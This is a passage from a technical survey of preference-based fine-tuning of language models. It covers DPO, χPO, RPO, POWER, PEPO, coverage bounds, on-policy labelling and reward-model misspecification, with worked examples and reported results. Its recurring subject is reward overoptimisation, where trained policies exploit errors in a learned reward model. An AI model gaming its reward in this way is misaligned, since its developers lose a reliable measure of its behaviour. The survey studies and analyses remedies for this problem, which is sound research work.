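where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and V is a limit on differences between implied rewards. This is a single-policy guarantee for neural networks as well as linear models, provided the class contains the solution of the penalised problem. However, it requires a β chosen for C(π*), which nobody knows in advance. With a β that depends only on known quantities, √C becomes C. Because the bound uses density ratios, it also can't benefit from shared features. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier guarantees use tighter measures of coverage that reflect the structure of the reward class.

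An example with one prompt and four answers shows the difference from DPO. Suppose the data contains n comparisons, and the reference policy gives answer 0 half the time, answers 1 and 2 with probability 1/(2n) each, and answer 3 the rest of the time. The model class contains only two reward functions, and both give answer 0 a reward of 0.5 and answer 3 a reward of 0. The true function gives answer 1 a reward of 1 and answer 2 a reward of 0, and the other swaps these two rewards. For large n, there is a 14% chance that no comparison includes answer 1 or 2. Both functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

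Nothing can help the learner find answer 1, but it should do at least as well as always giving answer 0. The table shows the loss relative to that policy when n = 1,000 and the learner has picked the wrong function.

| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

At β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless answer 2 about 96% of the time and χPO about 0.5% of the time. At β = 0.15, χPO does worse because its penalty is stronger for the same β, which keeps it too close to the reference policy. Even with the best β for each method, DPO loses about ten times as much as χPO.

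The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates against a fixed baseline, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

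χPO is far more robust to a small β and to long training. With the standard settings in the first row, though, the difference is within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that χPO prevents a collapse, but not that it produces a better policy than well-tuned DPO.

### Does a supervised loss prevent overoptimisation?

A simpler remedy is to add a supervised loss to DPO, so that the policy also learns to imitate good answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this loss from pessimism and call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). The derivation has four steps:

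1. For each policy, find the reward function that makes its advantage over a baseline policy small while still fitting the labels. A coefficient η sets the weight of the advantage relative to the fit.
2. Choose the policy that does best against its own least favourable reward, after subtracting a KL penalty.
3. Reverse the order, so that the adversary chooses the reward first and the policy responds. The best response is the exact solution of the KL-regularised problem.
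4. Express the reward through that policy, as in DPO. The adversary's pressure on the reward then becomes a supervised loss on the baseline's answers.

The final objective is the DPO loss plus ηβ times the average of −log π(y|x) over the baseline's answers. In practice, Liu and colleagues use the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline.

They illustrate the effect with three answers, a, b and c, and a single label marking a as better than b. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy never gives b, however it divides its probability between a and c. A policy trained with DPO may therefore give c half the time, even though nobody has labelled it. The supervised loss rules this out by raising the probability of a. Changing β would not, because it affects how strongly DPO responds to each comparison but not the direction of the response.

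Liu and colleagues prove that the policy chosen in step 2 falls short of any comparison policy by at most order (K² + 1)/√n, plus a term for the comparison policy's KL divergence from the reference. K is the coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues, so shared features can tighten the bound. In the tree example, K is at most 3.2, while the corresponding density-ratio factor is 724.

Huang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that DPO with a supervised loss doesn't have a single-policy guarantee. In their four-answer example, the policies derived from the two reward functions give the labelled answers the same probabilities, so the supervised loss can't distinguish between them. Adding a second prompt extends the counterexample to every β. With n labels, the learned policy's shortfall in reward can be a constant if β is at most 1/(2 log n), and of order 1/log n if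 β is larger. Going from a thousand labels to a million halves 1/log n but divides χPO's rate of 1/√n by about 32.

Both results are correct, and the conflict comes from step 3. Liu and colleagues' guarantee for step 2 holds for general reward classes. Reversing the order is valid if the class is compact and convex-like, which roughly means that for any two reward functions in the class, the class also contains one that serves the adversary at least as well as their average. Linear rewards with bounded weights satisfy this condition, but the class in the counterexample contains only two functions and not their average.

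Letting the adversary also choose averages of the two reward functions fixes the problem in the example. The equal average gives answers 0, 1 and 2 a reward of 0.5 each, and the adversary chooses it over the original two because the policy can gain less under it. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the resulting policy gives answer 0 more than 99% of the time and loses almost nothing.

It is unclear whether a language model's reward class is close enough to convex. Huang and colleagues consider the condition unrealistic, since averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't average their outputs. However, a larger network can represent the average of two smaller ones, so convexity may fail less severely than it does in a class of two functions.

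Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, raise a different objection to the counterexample. The counterexample requires the policy to change its probabilities for answers that never appear in the data, which gradient training wouldn't do if each answer had its own parameter. The objection is weaker for neural networks, where training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

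The experiments with RPO show modest gains. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with RPO, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of models trained with DPO. RPO's win rates were 56% and 54%, but each comparison used only 150 prompts, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the Mistral model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the Gemma model. Liu and colleagues also report that RPO kept the probability of preferred answers higher during training, but this is weak evidence of better answers because the supervised loss raises that probability directly.

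### Preferences without a single reward

All these methods assume that a reward function explains people's preferences. If that assumption is wrong, people might prefer answer a to b, b to c and c to a, so there may be no best answer. Researchers then often look for a Nash policy, whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy.

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows how pessimism can go wrong, using an example with three answers. The labels establish that answer 1 always beats answer 2, but nobody has compared answer 3 with either. Answer 3 might beat both of the others, or it might lose to answer 1. Because the pessimistic policy is chosen for its worst case, it guards against both possibilities by giving answer 3 half the time, even though the data contain no information about that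 answer.

They fix this by limiting the opponent to answers the data cover. The pessimistic policy then always gives answer 1. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee for general preferences if the opponent may choose freely, so some restriction is unavoidable.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called P3O. It trains a policy to win comparisons and a preference model to make that policy lose without contradicting the labels. PRPO is a simpler version that uses a reward model. On summarisation and helpfulness tasks, both reached a higher win rate against the reference policy than DPO or ordinary reinforcement learning, and their quality did not decline with further training. The comparison is fairer than one against an untuned baseline because the researchers tuned the rival methods to avoid reward hacking, which required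 a strong KL penalty. However, the only judge was one language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### When another model wrote the answers

χPO measures distance from the reference policy, so its guarantee requires the labelled answers to come from that policy. Developers often use public datasets whose answers come from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4. A policy can then be close to its reference and still be far from the data.

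Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can make χPO fail. They construct problems with three answers in which more than half the data cover the best answer, but a bad answer appears preferred by chance. With a probability of about 10%, DPO, χPO (for β up to 1/3) and two other methods do more than 0.15 worse than the best available policy. The guarantee for χPO doesn't apply here because it assumes that the data come from the reference policy.

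Their method, POWER, drops the reference policy from the objective. It maximises reward plus a weighted entropy,

−Σ w(y)π(y|x) log π(y|x),

against an adversarial reward function like the one in RPO. The weight w(y) is one divided by the length of the answer, which discourages long answers. The loss bound has the same form as RPO's, but the KL term, which can be unlimited, becomes a term that grows only with the logarithms of the vocabulary size and the maximum answer length. The practical version also relies on reversing the order of policy and adversary, so it needs a similar condition on the reward class.

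Pessimism creates a second problem when the reference policy is already good. If a good answer has few labels and loses by chance, training will make the policy worse than it started. POWER fails in this way too. Rashidinejad and Tian add "dynamic labels", which move during training towards the value at which the model would stop changing. For pairs that appear rarely in the data, the label reaches that value before the model has changed much, so the model keeps its original preference. For common pairs, the model learns the annotators' preference before the label reaches that value. Unlike a lower bound on reward, this method relies on the reference policy wherever annotators' labels are scarce.

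The experiments used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. Two settings used existing answers from the HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback datasets. In the other two, the initial model generated new answers, and only those that a reward model scored highest and lowest were kept. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing answers | UltraFeedback, existing answers | HelpSteer2, own answers | UltraFeedback, own answers |
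|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0% | 4.8% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 18.3% | 19.1% | 39.9% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 13.2% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 23.7% | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.5% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

χPO trails DPO by 7 to 9 points on existing answers but is level or slightly ahead on the model's own. This is what its assumption would predict. The initial models also differ between the settings, however, and a strong penalty may simply cost more when the initial model is weak and has more to learn.

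Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid density ratios altogether. Their method, PEPO, is an ensemble of policies instead of reward models:

1. Split the comparisons into separate subsets of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each subset with a slightly more cautious version of DPO.
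3. Give each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy assigns it, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale.

Suppose two policies give three answers probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the correction is negligible. The minimums are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the combined policy chooses the second answer half the time. Summing the minimums over every possible text is impossible, but rejection sampling avoids the sum. It draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability for the answer. This takes 1.7 draws on average in the example, and more draws when the policies disagree more.

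Because each policy learns from different labels, their disagreement reflects how scarce the labels are, and the developer doesn't need to know where the answers came from. Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's loss on the KL-regularised objective is at most of order

√(C e^R |X||A|² log(1/δ)/n),

where |X| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of possible answers. The number of labels required grows in proportion to C, without tuning to C as in χPO. (They put RPO's requirement at C⁴, but the Cauchy–Schwarz bound above implies that K² is at most (C − 1)/2 when the baseline is the data distribution, which reduces it to C².)

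The factor |A|² makes the bound useless for free text, and Barla and colleagues leave more general policy classes as an open problem. The theory also requires 43 policies for one prompt, 100 answers and δ = 0.05. The experiments worked best with two or three because each additional policy leaves fewer labels for the others.

With UltraFeedback, a faster version of PEPO that combines probabilities token by token beat the initial model in 76.1% of comparisons for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral. χPO reached 70.7% and 82.8%, and DPO with a supervised loss reached 69.7% and 72.4%. These figures come from each method's best training epoch, so they don't include the harm from training too long. PEPO has to run several policies to generate an answer, and it doesn't produce a single model that developers could train further.

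### Limiting the density ratio at selection time

If no two candidates have the same score, best-of-n sampling has an average density ratio of n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, but a KL divergence of only about log n − 1. At n = 1,000, the average density ratio is 500 and the KL divergence is 5.9. This helps explain why drawing more candidates can lower true reward even though the policy seems to stay close to the reference.

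*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the chi-squared penalty at this stage, without any further training. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a density ratio of

max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β),

where λ makes the average ratio over the reference policy's answers equal to one. Because this ratio has a known upper limit, the method can draw answers from the reference policy and accept each with a probability proportional to it.

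For example, suppose the reward model scores 999 of 1,000 candidates evenly between 0 and 1 and mistakenly gives the last a score of 2. Best-of-1,000 always picks that last candidate. With β = 0.25, λ is about 0.29 and the penalised rule picks it only 0.7% of the time. However, the rule's other choices average about 0.76, although some candidates score close to 1. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that drawing more candidates doesn't degrade the method's performance, unlike that of ordinary best-of-n. Yu and colleagues' penalty for unusual answers doesn't limit how often the policy chooses any one answer.

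### Combining a distance penalty with data selection

An optimal design changes the distribution of the labelled answers, so the reference policy may no longer describe the data, even if it generated every candidate. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 98% of the time and answers B and C 1% of the time each, and the design includes all three pairs equally often. Each answer then makes up a third of the labelled answers. A policy that always gives C has an average density ratio of 3 relative to the labelled answers but 100 relative to the reference policy. χPO uses the reference policy, so it would penalise that policy far too heavily.

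The opposite error, penalising an unlabelled answer too little, is more dangerous. A design may leave out a common answer because other comparisons already cover its features, as the D-optimal design did with one pair in the earlier three-pair pool. χPO would hardly penalise that answer, despite its lack of labels, because it is common under the reference policy. This is harmless if the features are right, but if they are wrong, the penalty gives almost no protection against the resulting reward error.

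Common ways of building preference data have the same effect. Rashidinejad and Tian generated ten answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Mid-scoring answers then appear in the data at 2% of the rate at which the model produces them, and answers at either extreme appear at up to five times their natural rate. For UltraFeedback, they generated five answers per prompt, which leaves mid-scoring answers at 31% of their natural rate.

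One possible correction is to measure the chi-squared divergence from the distribution of labelled answers, π_data, and keep the KL penalty relative to the reference policy, π_ref. In χPO, t + log t would become π/π_data + log(π/π_ref). The developer would need to estimate π_data for complete answers, perhaps by fine-tuning a copy of the model on all the labelled answers, preferred and rejected. Errors in that estimate would affect the penalty.

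Selecting only the prompts, and drawing both answers from the reference policy, is less disruptive than selecting answers because the density ratios for each prompt remain correct. The remaining mismatch is between the labelled prompts and those the policy will receive in use. Liu and colleagues show that this mismatch multiplies their loss bound by at most the largest ratio between the two prompt distributions. If one type of prompt is a tenth as common in the labelled data as in use, the bound is up to ten times larger.

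RPO and POWER can use designed data more easily, because they need only examples of the baseline's answers, which the dataset provides. PEPO needs no distribution, but it divides the labels into subsets for several policies. Its proof assumes that repeated labels on the same comparison are spread evenly across the subsets. A developer could easily arrange this, because an optimal design often assigns many labels to a few pairs.

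## When the trained policy leaves the labelled answers

An optimal design limits the error only for answers that its candidate pool can represent. Developers usually fill the pool before training with answers sampled from the reference policy. Training then moves the policy towards answers that the reference policy rarely gives, and some of these may differ from the baseline in ways that no candidate pair does.

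### Outside the candidate pool

Suppose a reward depends on two features, length and detail, and the longer answers in the pool are always more detailed. The pool contains two feature differences, (1, 1) and (1, 0.8). The D-optimal design assigns half of the labels to each, which gives both a scaled variance of 2, the best possible under the theorem with two features. With 10,000 labels on nearly tied pairs, the standard error of either reward difference is 0.03.

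Suppose training produces an answer that is longer than the baseline's but no more detailed, so that v = (1, 0). This change is smaller than the difference within either pair in the pool, but it equals −4 times (1, 1) plus 5 times (1, 0.8), so its scaled variance is 2(4² + 5²) = 82. Its standard error is 0.18, more than six times that of the labelled pairs.

In general, if v = Σ aᵢzᵢ for pairs zᵢ in the pool, the triangle inequality gives

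√(vᵀS⁻¹v) ≤ √d · Σ|aᵢ|

under a G-optimal design. A policy that only mixes candidate answers has coefficients that add up to at most 1, which is why the usual guarantee covers it. Outside the pool the sum can be any size. If v has a component that no candidate pair has, the width is unlimited.

Even the best design for (1, 0), which splits the labels 4 to 5, lowers its scaled variance only from 82 to 81. Adding a single pair with the difference (1, 0) to the pool lowers it to 2. A developer would therefore gain much more from widening the pool than from reallocating labels within it. One way to widen it might be to ask a model for long answers with little detail.

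Pessimism can still penalise answers outside the pool, because its penalty depends on v. With the multiplier of 2.4 for two features, it subtracts 0.43 from the estimated advantage of the longer answer, compared with 0.07 for a labelled difference. This protects the policy only if the reward stays linear outside the pool, where there are no labels to check that.

### How far trained policies move

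*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average density ratio between a trained policy and its starting point exceeds exp(25), about 72 billion. The figure comes from a plot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes the training of early assistants at Anthropic.

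The plot shows reward model scores against the square root of the KL divergence and doesn't show density ratios. Ye and colleagues probably started from a KL divergence of about 25, since the average density ratio is at least the exponential of the KL divergence. Over a 200-token answer, a divergence of 25 makes each token only about 13% more likely on average.

Ye and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between Gemma 7B, which generated the answers, and Gemma 2B, the model they wanted to train. It averaged 456.4 across 15,000 prompts, which implies an average density ratio of at least 10¹⁹⁸. They conclude that developers are unlikely to learn the optimal policy from a fixed dataset.

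These numbers make guarantees based on density ratios useless, but Ye and colleagues' theorem uses a coefficient based on errors in the preference model. That coefficient can be far smaller than the density ratio, as in the earlier tree example.

Bai and colleagues provide more direct evidence of harm. They fitted one reward model to each half of their comparisons, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model's score was lower. The true shortfall may be larger, since the two models can share errors. The KL penalty did little to prevent this, because its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence was usually below 100, so it usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward.

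Their harmlessness data show how a gap in the labelled answers can affect behaviour. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answer in each pair, so the data contained little information about very good replies to harmful requests. Training pushed the policies' harmlessness scores into the upper tail of the labelled range, and many of the policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

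Developers can limit the problem by restricting the prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often destabilised training or made it collapse, so its developers used only prompts from the preference dataset. They also left out mathematics, because including it lowered performance on a competition benchmark by 2%. Even with these restrictions, the policy can still give answers unlike those in the preference data. In the same study, larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled such answers better.

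### A ceiling on the gain from offline comparisons

Aouad and colleagues prove a limit that applies however a developer chooses the pairs in advance and trains the policy. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. The developer chooses M pairs without knowing their rewards. (M is the number of comparisons here, not the information matrix.) If the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K, its average reward can rise by at most

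σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit involving K holds because a policy close to one that ignores rewards can't concentrate much on the best answers. The limit involving M holds because M comparisons include at most 2M different answers. Since rewards are independent, an answer that nobody compared keeps its prior mean whatever the labels are, so choosing it gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore gain no more than the best compared answer that suits the prompt, and the highest of N normal draws grows only as √(2 log N).

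Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets that achieve a gain of the same order, √min(log M, K), by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers. This also works with noisy labels, but the constant then depends on the noise.

If p is one in a thousand, the gain can be at most 3.3σ with 100,000 comparisons and 3.9σ with a million. The KL divergence at which this ceiling stops rising increases from 5.3 to 7.6. Even if every answer suited every prompt, a developer would need about 36 billion comparisons for the ceiling to keep rising up to a divergence of 25.

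This limit applies to every policy a developer could compute from the labels, so pessimism can't overcome it. However, optimal design relies on generalisation between answers, which the assumption of independent rewards rules out.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts. They fitted proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any value of n.

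For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the larger proxies, the line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99%. When the researchers added label noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the fits fell to about 95% or 96%, and log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy.

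This is good evidence that the gain grows very slowly with the number of labels, but weaker evidence for the square root, because √(log M) and log M are almost linearly related over this range. It also doesn't confirm the explanation in the proof. Nobody had compared any of the answers to the new prompts, so if rewards were independent, the proxies could not have improved on random choice. Aouad and colleagues let p stand for the overlap between prompts, which is a rough substitute for generalisation. The largest KL divergence they tested was 8, well below 25, and they used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer with only human labels couldn't do.

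### Fresh labels from each new policy

Developers who can collect labels during training can have people compare the policy's answers as it changes. Bai and colleagues tested this by training one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from their original dataset and another on the same number of comparisons from a mixture. The mixture was split evenly among original comparisons, comparisons of answers selected by a reward model, and comparisons of answers from successive trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

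Kim and colleagues explain this advantage for policies that are linear in fixed features. Their coverage coefficient C is the smallest number such that, in every direction, the features of the optimal policy's answers vary at most C times as much as those of the sampling policy's answers. They prove that if all n labelled pairs come from the reference policy, any method's worst-case error in the policy's weights is at least of order √(C/n), ignoring factors that depend on the number of features.

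C can fall during training if new answers are labelled along the way. The procedure samples pairs of answers from the current policy, has them labelled, fits a new policy with DPO, and repeats, keeping DPO's reference policy fixed throughout. A more accurate policy usually covers the optimal policy better, so the next batch of pairs sampled from it is more informative.

As a simplified example, suppose the error bound starts at 3, a policy with error r has C = e^(2r), and the next bound is √(C/100).

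| Batches labelled | Bound, sampling from the latest policy | Bound, sampling from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Sampling from the reference policy would take about 315 batches to reach 0.11. But the fresh labels help only if the batches are large enough. If the batches were less than 45% as large, the first bound would be above 3, so nothing would guarantee any improvement.

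The proof that coverage improves from round to round relies on five assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward.
- The optimal policy belongs to the linear class, and its weights are no larger than a known limit R.
- The optimal policy's answers vary in every feature direction.
- The worst coverage within a given distance of the optimal policy grows regularly with that distance. Kim and colleagues can replace it with a smooth upper bound such as e^(2r) if it doesn't.
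- Every batch exceeds a threshold proportional to C.

The batch threshold in the proof is very high. With 36 features, it is at least 3.7 million labels multiplied by C. The result therefore explains why fresh labels can help, but a developer can't use it to decide how many to collect.

To reach an error of ε, offline sampling needs on the order of C/ε² labels, while on-policy sampling needs on the order of R²/ε² + C log(R/ε). Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, which is true of the factor multiplying C. The total still grows as 1/ε² in both cases, so for very small ε, on-policy sampling reduces the number of labels by a factor of about C/R². The hard cases in the lower bound are also unusual because they have a concentrated reference policy and a nearly uniform optimal one, whereas preference training usually makes a policy more concentrated.

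The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32.0% to 45.4% after three rounds of on-policy DPO, and to 41.3% after three passes over a fixed dataset. Ye and colleagues used a different set-up without length adjustment and report a larger difference, with 17.7% for their iterative method and 9.4% for their best offline one. In both studies, the on-policy method also received extra labels, so the experiment by Bai and colleagues is better evidence that the choice of answers matters when the number of labels is fixed. None of these results shows how best to divide a labelling budget. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also concludes that labelling answers closer to the policy's own reduces the mismatch, but it does not derive a rule for allocating labels.

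### Two rounds with a precomputed design

The lower bound for offline learners applies to pairs sampled from the reference policy. Kim and colleagues avoid it by sampling pairs differently, in two rounds. In each round, half of the comparisons come from their preferential G-optimal design and half from the current policy. With on the order of dR²/ε² labels per round, ignoring logarithmic factors, two rounds reduce the error to ε, measured by its effect on the optimal policy's answers. The number of labels no longer depends on C.

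The design's labels make the first estimate accurate enough for every answer that the resulting policy gives each answer a probability within a constant factor of the optimal policy's. In the second round, labels from this policy reduce the errors that matter most. By the same argument, using the design alone would require about d² times as many labels, because the design allows a scaled variance of up to d².

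This is the strongest theoretical case for combining a precomputed design with fresh labels. But the guarantee requires ε to be at most about 1/d, so each round needs at least on the order of d³R² labels. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 47,000R² labels for 36 features and 69 billion R² for 4,096.

The design also covers every possible answer to every prompt. For a language model, a developer would have to compute it over a finite pool of answers, and the policy could then produce answers outside that pool, as in the example of length and detail. Kim and colleagues did not test this design in their experiments.

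### When training itself reduces coverage

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that coverage can get worse during training with REINFORCE, even if the reward is exactly right. REINFORCE repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that most increases its average reward. They measure coverage as the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability that the policy gives an optimal answer.

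For any target loss ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with one prompt in which the starting model gives an optimal answer at least a sixth of the time, but REINFORCE drives that probability down until it is exponentially small in 1/√ε, even as the average reward keeps rising. Recovering then takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients. A KL penalty to the starting model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a loss of ε is too weak to preserve coverage. Drawing 25 answers from the same starting model and keeping the best would miss an optimal answer only about 1% of the time.

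A small example shows how the best answer can start to become less likely during training. Suppose a policy gives the best answer, worth 1, 17% of the time, a good answer worth 0.9 70% of the time, and a worthless one otherwise. The average reward is 0.8. A gradient step changes each answer's score within the policy in proportion to its probability times its reward above the average. The best answer's score rises by 0.034 times the step size, but the good answer's rises by 0.07 times the step size because the policy gives it much more often. The best answer's probability then falls slightly as the policy shifts away from the worthless answer. In the problems that Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct, the decline is exponentially large.

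Huang, Jiang and colleagues argue that online DPO with a fixed reference policy is prone to the same collapse. This is compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, who assume that each round finds the best-fitting policy within a class of bounded weights. The collapse occurs during the gradient steps, which they don't analyse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove the collapse for REINFORCE but not for online DPO, so it is unclear how often it affects preference training.

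Their remedy is to reset the reference policy to the latest policy at regular intervals and use a strong KL penalty in between. They prove that, if each stage is solved accurately enough, then on most prompts every policy along the way gives optimal answers at least half as often as the starting model does.

The resets are riskier when the reward is only an estimate. If each stage is solved exactly, ten stages with β = 1 produce the same policy as one stage with β = 0.1, and each further reset moves the policy closer to the greedy one. Kim and colleagues criticise REBEL, another method that updates its reference policy, for this reason. Its length-adjusted win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell only slightly, to 42.9%, by the fifth. Resets solve an optimisation problem by removing the limit on how far the policy can move, so a developer using an uncertain reward model would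 need another safeguard, such as an uncertainty penalty or a limit on the number of resets.

### Conservative training before further optimisation

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that cautious offline training made later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then optimised each version against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models and tracked its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They call this second phase online, although it used no new preference labels.

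To measure damage, they divided the reward score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over training.

| DPO's β | Damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The evidence for a general effect is weak. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so they can't support the reported p-value below 0.05. The KL penalty in the second phase also increased with β, so the runs differed in more than their offline training. The gap was negative most of the time and reached about −3 million in the run with the lowest β, probably because the starting reward score was close to zero. That would make runs with different starting scores hard to compare.

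Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that a larger β makes the policy less varied and therefore easier to exploit, but the three policies had nearly equal entropy, between about 0.81 and 0.82, before the second phase. The main text also states that entropy can't increase with β, while the proof in the appendix derives the opposite.

The study uses "conservatism" to mean staying near a reference policy. It doesn't test pessimism in the sense of penalising uncertain rewards, because its second phase maximised the average of the three reward models without subtracting anything for their disagreement. At most, the results suggest that staying close to a reference policy during offline training won't protect a policy that developers later optimise against an unreliable reward model.

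## When the error is not variance

When labels are biased or the reward model has the wrong form, more labels shrink the confidence ellipsoid around the wrong reward without correcting the error. A good design shrinks it faster, and once it is small, pessimism hardly penalises policies that exploit the error. Liu and colleagues, whose method combines design and pessimism, acknowledge that if the features can't express people's true preferences, the reward estimate may be biased and the resulting policy worse.

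### A line through two endpoints

Suppose the only feature is an answer's length x, which runs from −1 for the shortest answers to 1 for the longest, and the true reward is

r(x) = 0.5x − x².

The best answers are slightly longer than medium, at x = 0.25. The longest answers are 0.5 worse than medium ones, and the shortest are 1.5 worse.

The reward model is a straight line, θx. An optimal design for a line uses every label to compare the longest answer with the shortest, because that pair determines the slope most precisely. The longest answer is better than the shortest by 1, so the estimated slope approaches 0.5, and the model predicts that the longest answer beats a medium one by 0.5. The table shows what a pessimistic policy does with this estimate when medium answers are the baseline.

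| Labels | 95% interval for the longest answer's advantage | Pessimistic choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.20 to 1.20 | medium | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.28 to 0.72 | longest | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 to 0.52 | longest | 0.56 |

The true advantage is −0.5. Pessimism protects the policy only while labels are scarce, and collecting more of them makes the result worse.

These labels can't reveal the mistake, because a line fits any two points. The same is true of any design with as many distinct pairs as weights, like the D-optimal design for the earlier three-pair pool, because the model can match every observed preference rate exactly, whatever the true reward is. In the length example, 200 labels could reveal the curve if half compared the longest answer with a medium one and half compared a medium answer with the shortest. The two halves would give slopes of about −0.5 and 1.5, which differ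 by six standard errors. But if the reward were a line, each of these labels would carry only about a quarter as much information about its slope.

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, analysed this conflict for direct measurements. They fitted a straight line to a quadratic function on the interval from −1 to 1, and measured the error as the average variance plus the average squared bias. The measurements should lie as far out as possible if only variance matters, but their root-mean-square distance from the centre should be 0.58 if only bias matters. The best distance is 0.62 when the two contribute equally, and only 0.72 even when variance contributes four times as much as bias. Box and Draper suggest that a designer who has to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore variance.

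Bias becomes more important as the amount of data grows. With a curvature of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 2, their formula gives equal contributions from bias and variance at about 80 measurements.

The recommended distances don't apply to comparisons. In the length example, comparing x = −a with x = a gives a slope of 0.5 for every a, so moving the pair inwards wouldn't help. Box and Draper's other requirement, that a design should make it possible to check the model, still applies. They point out that measurements all equally far from the centre can miss some kinds of curvature entirely, so they add measurements at the centre to detect it, which in the length example would be answers of medium length.

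### Misspecification and the number of features

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, bound the damage when a linear model is slightly wrong everywhere. They consider direct measurements of reward, but the argument also works for measured reward differences. Suppose some linear function predicts the reward difference of every candidate pair to within ε, and let Δᵢ be its error on pair i. If a developer fits the weights by least squares, these errors change a policy's estimated advantage by

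Σ wᵢΔᵢvᵀS⁻¹zᵢ ≤ ε Σ wᵢ|vᵀS⁻¹zᵢ| ≤ ε√(vᵀS⁻¹v).

The last step holds because the average of absolute values is at most their root mean square. The linear function's error on the policy itself can add another ε.

The scaled variance vᵀS⁻¹v therefore limits the bias as well as the sampling error, and an optimal design keeps both small. Under that design, the total bias is at most ε(1 + √d) for any policy that mixes candidate answers. In the earlier pool, where 99% of pairs differed in one feature and 1% in another, the limit is 11ε under random labelling and 2.4ε under the optimal design.

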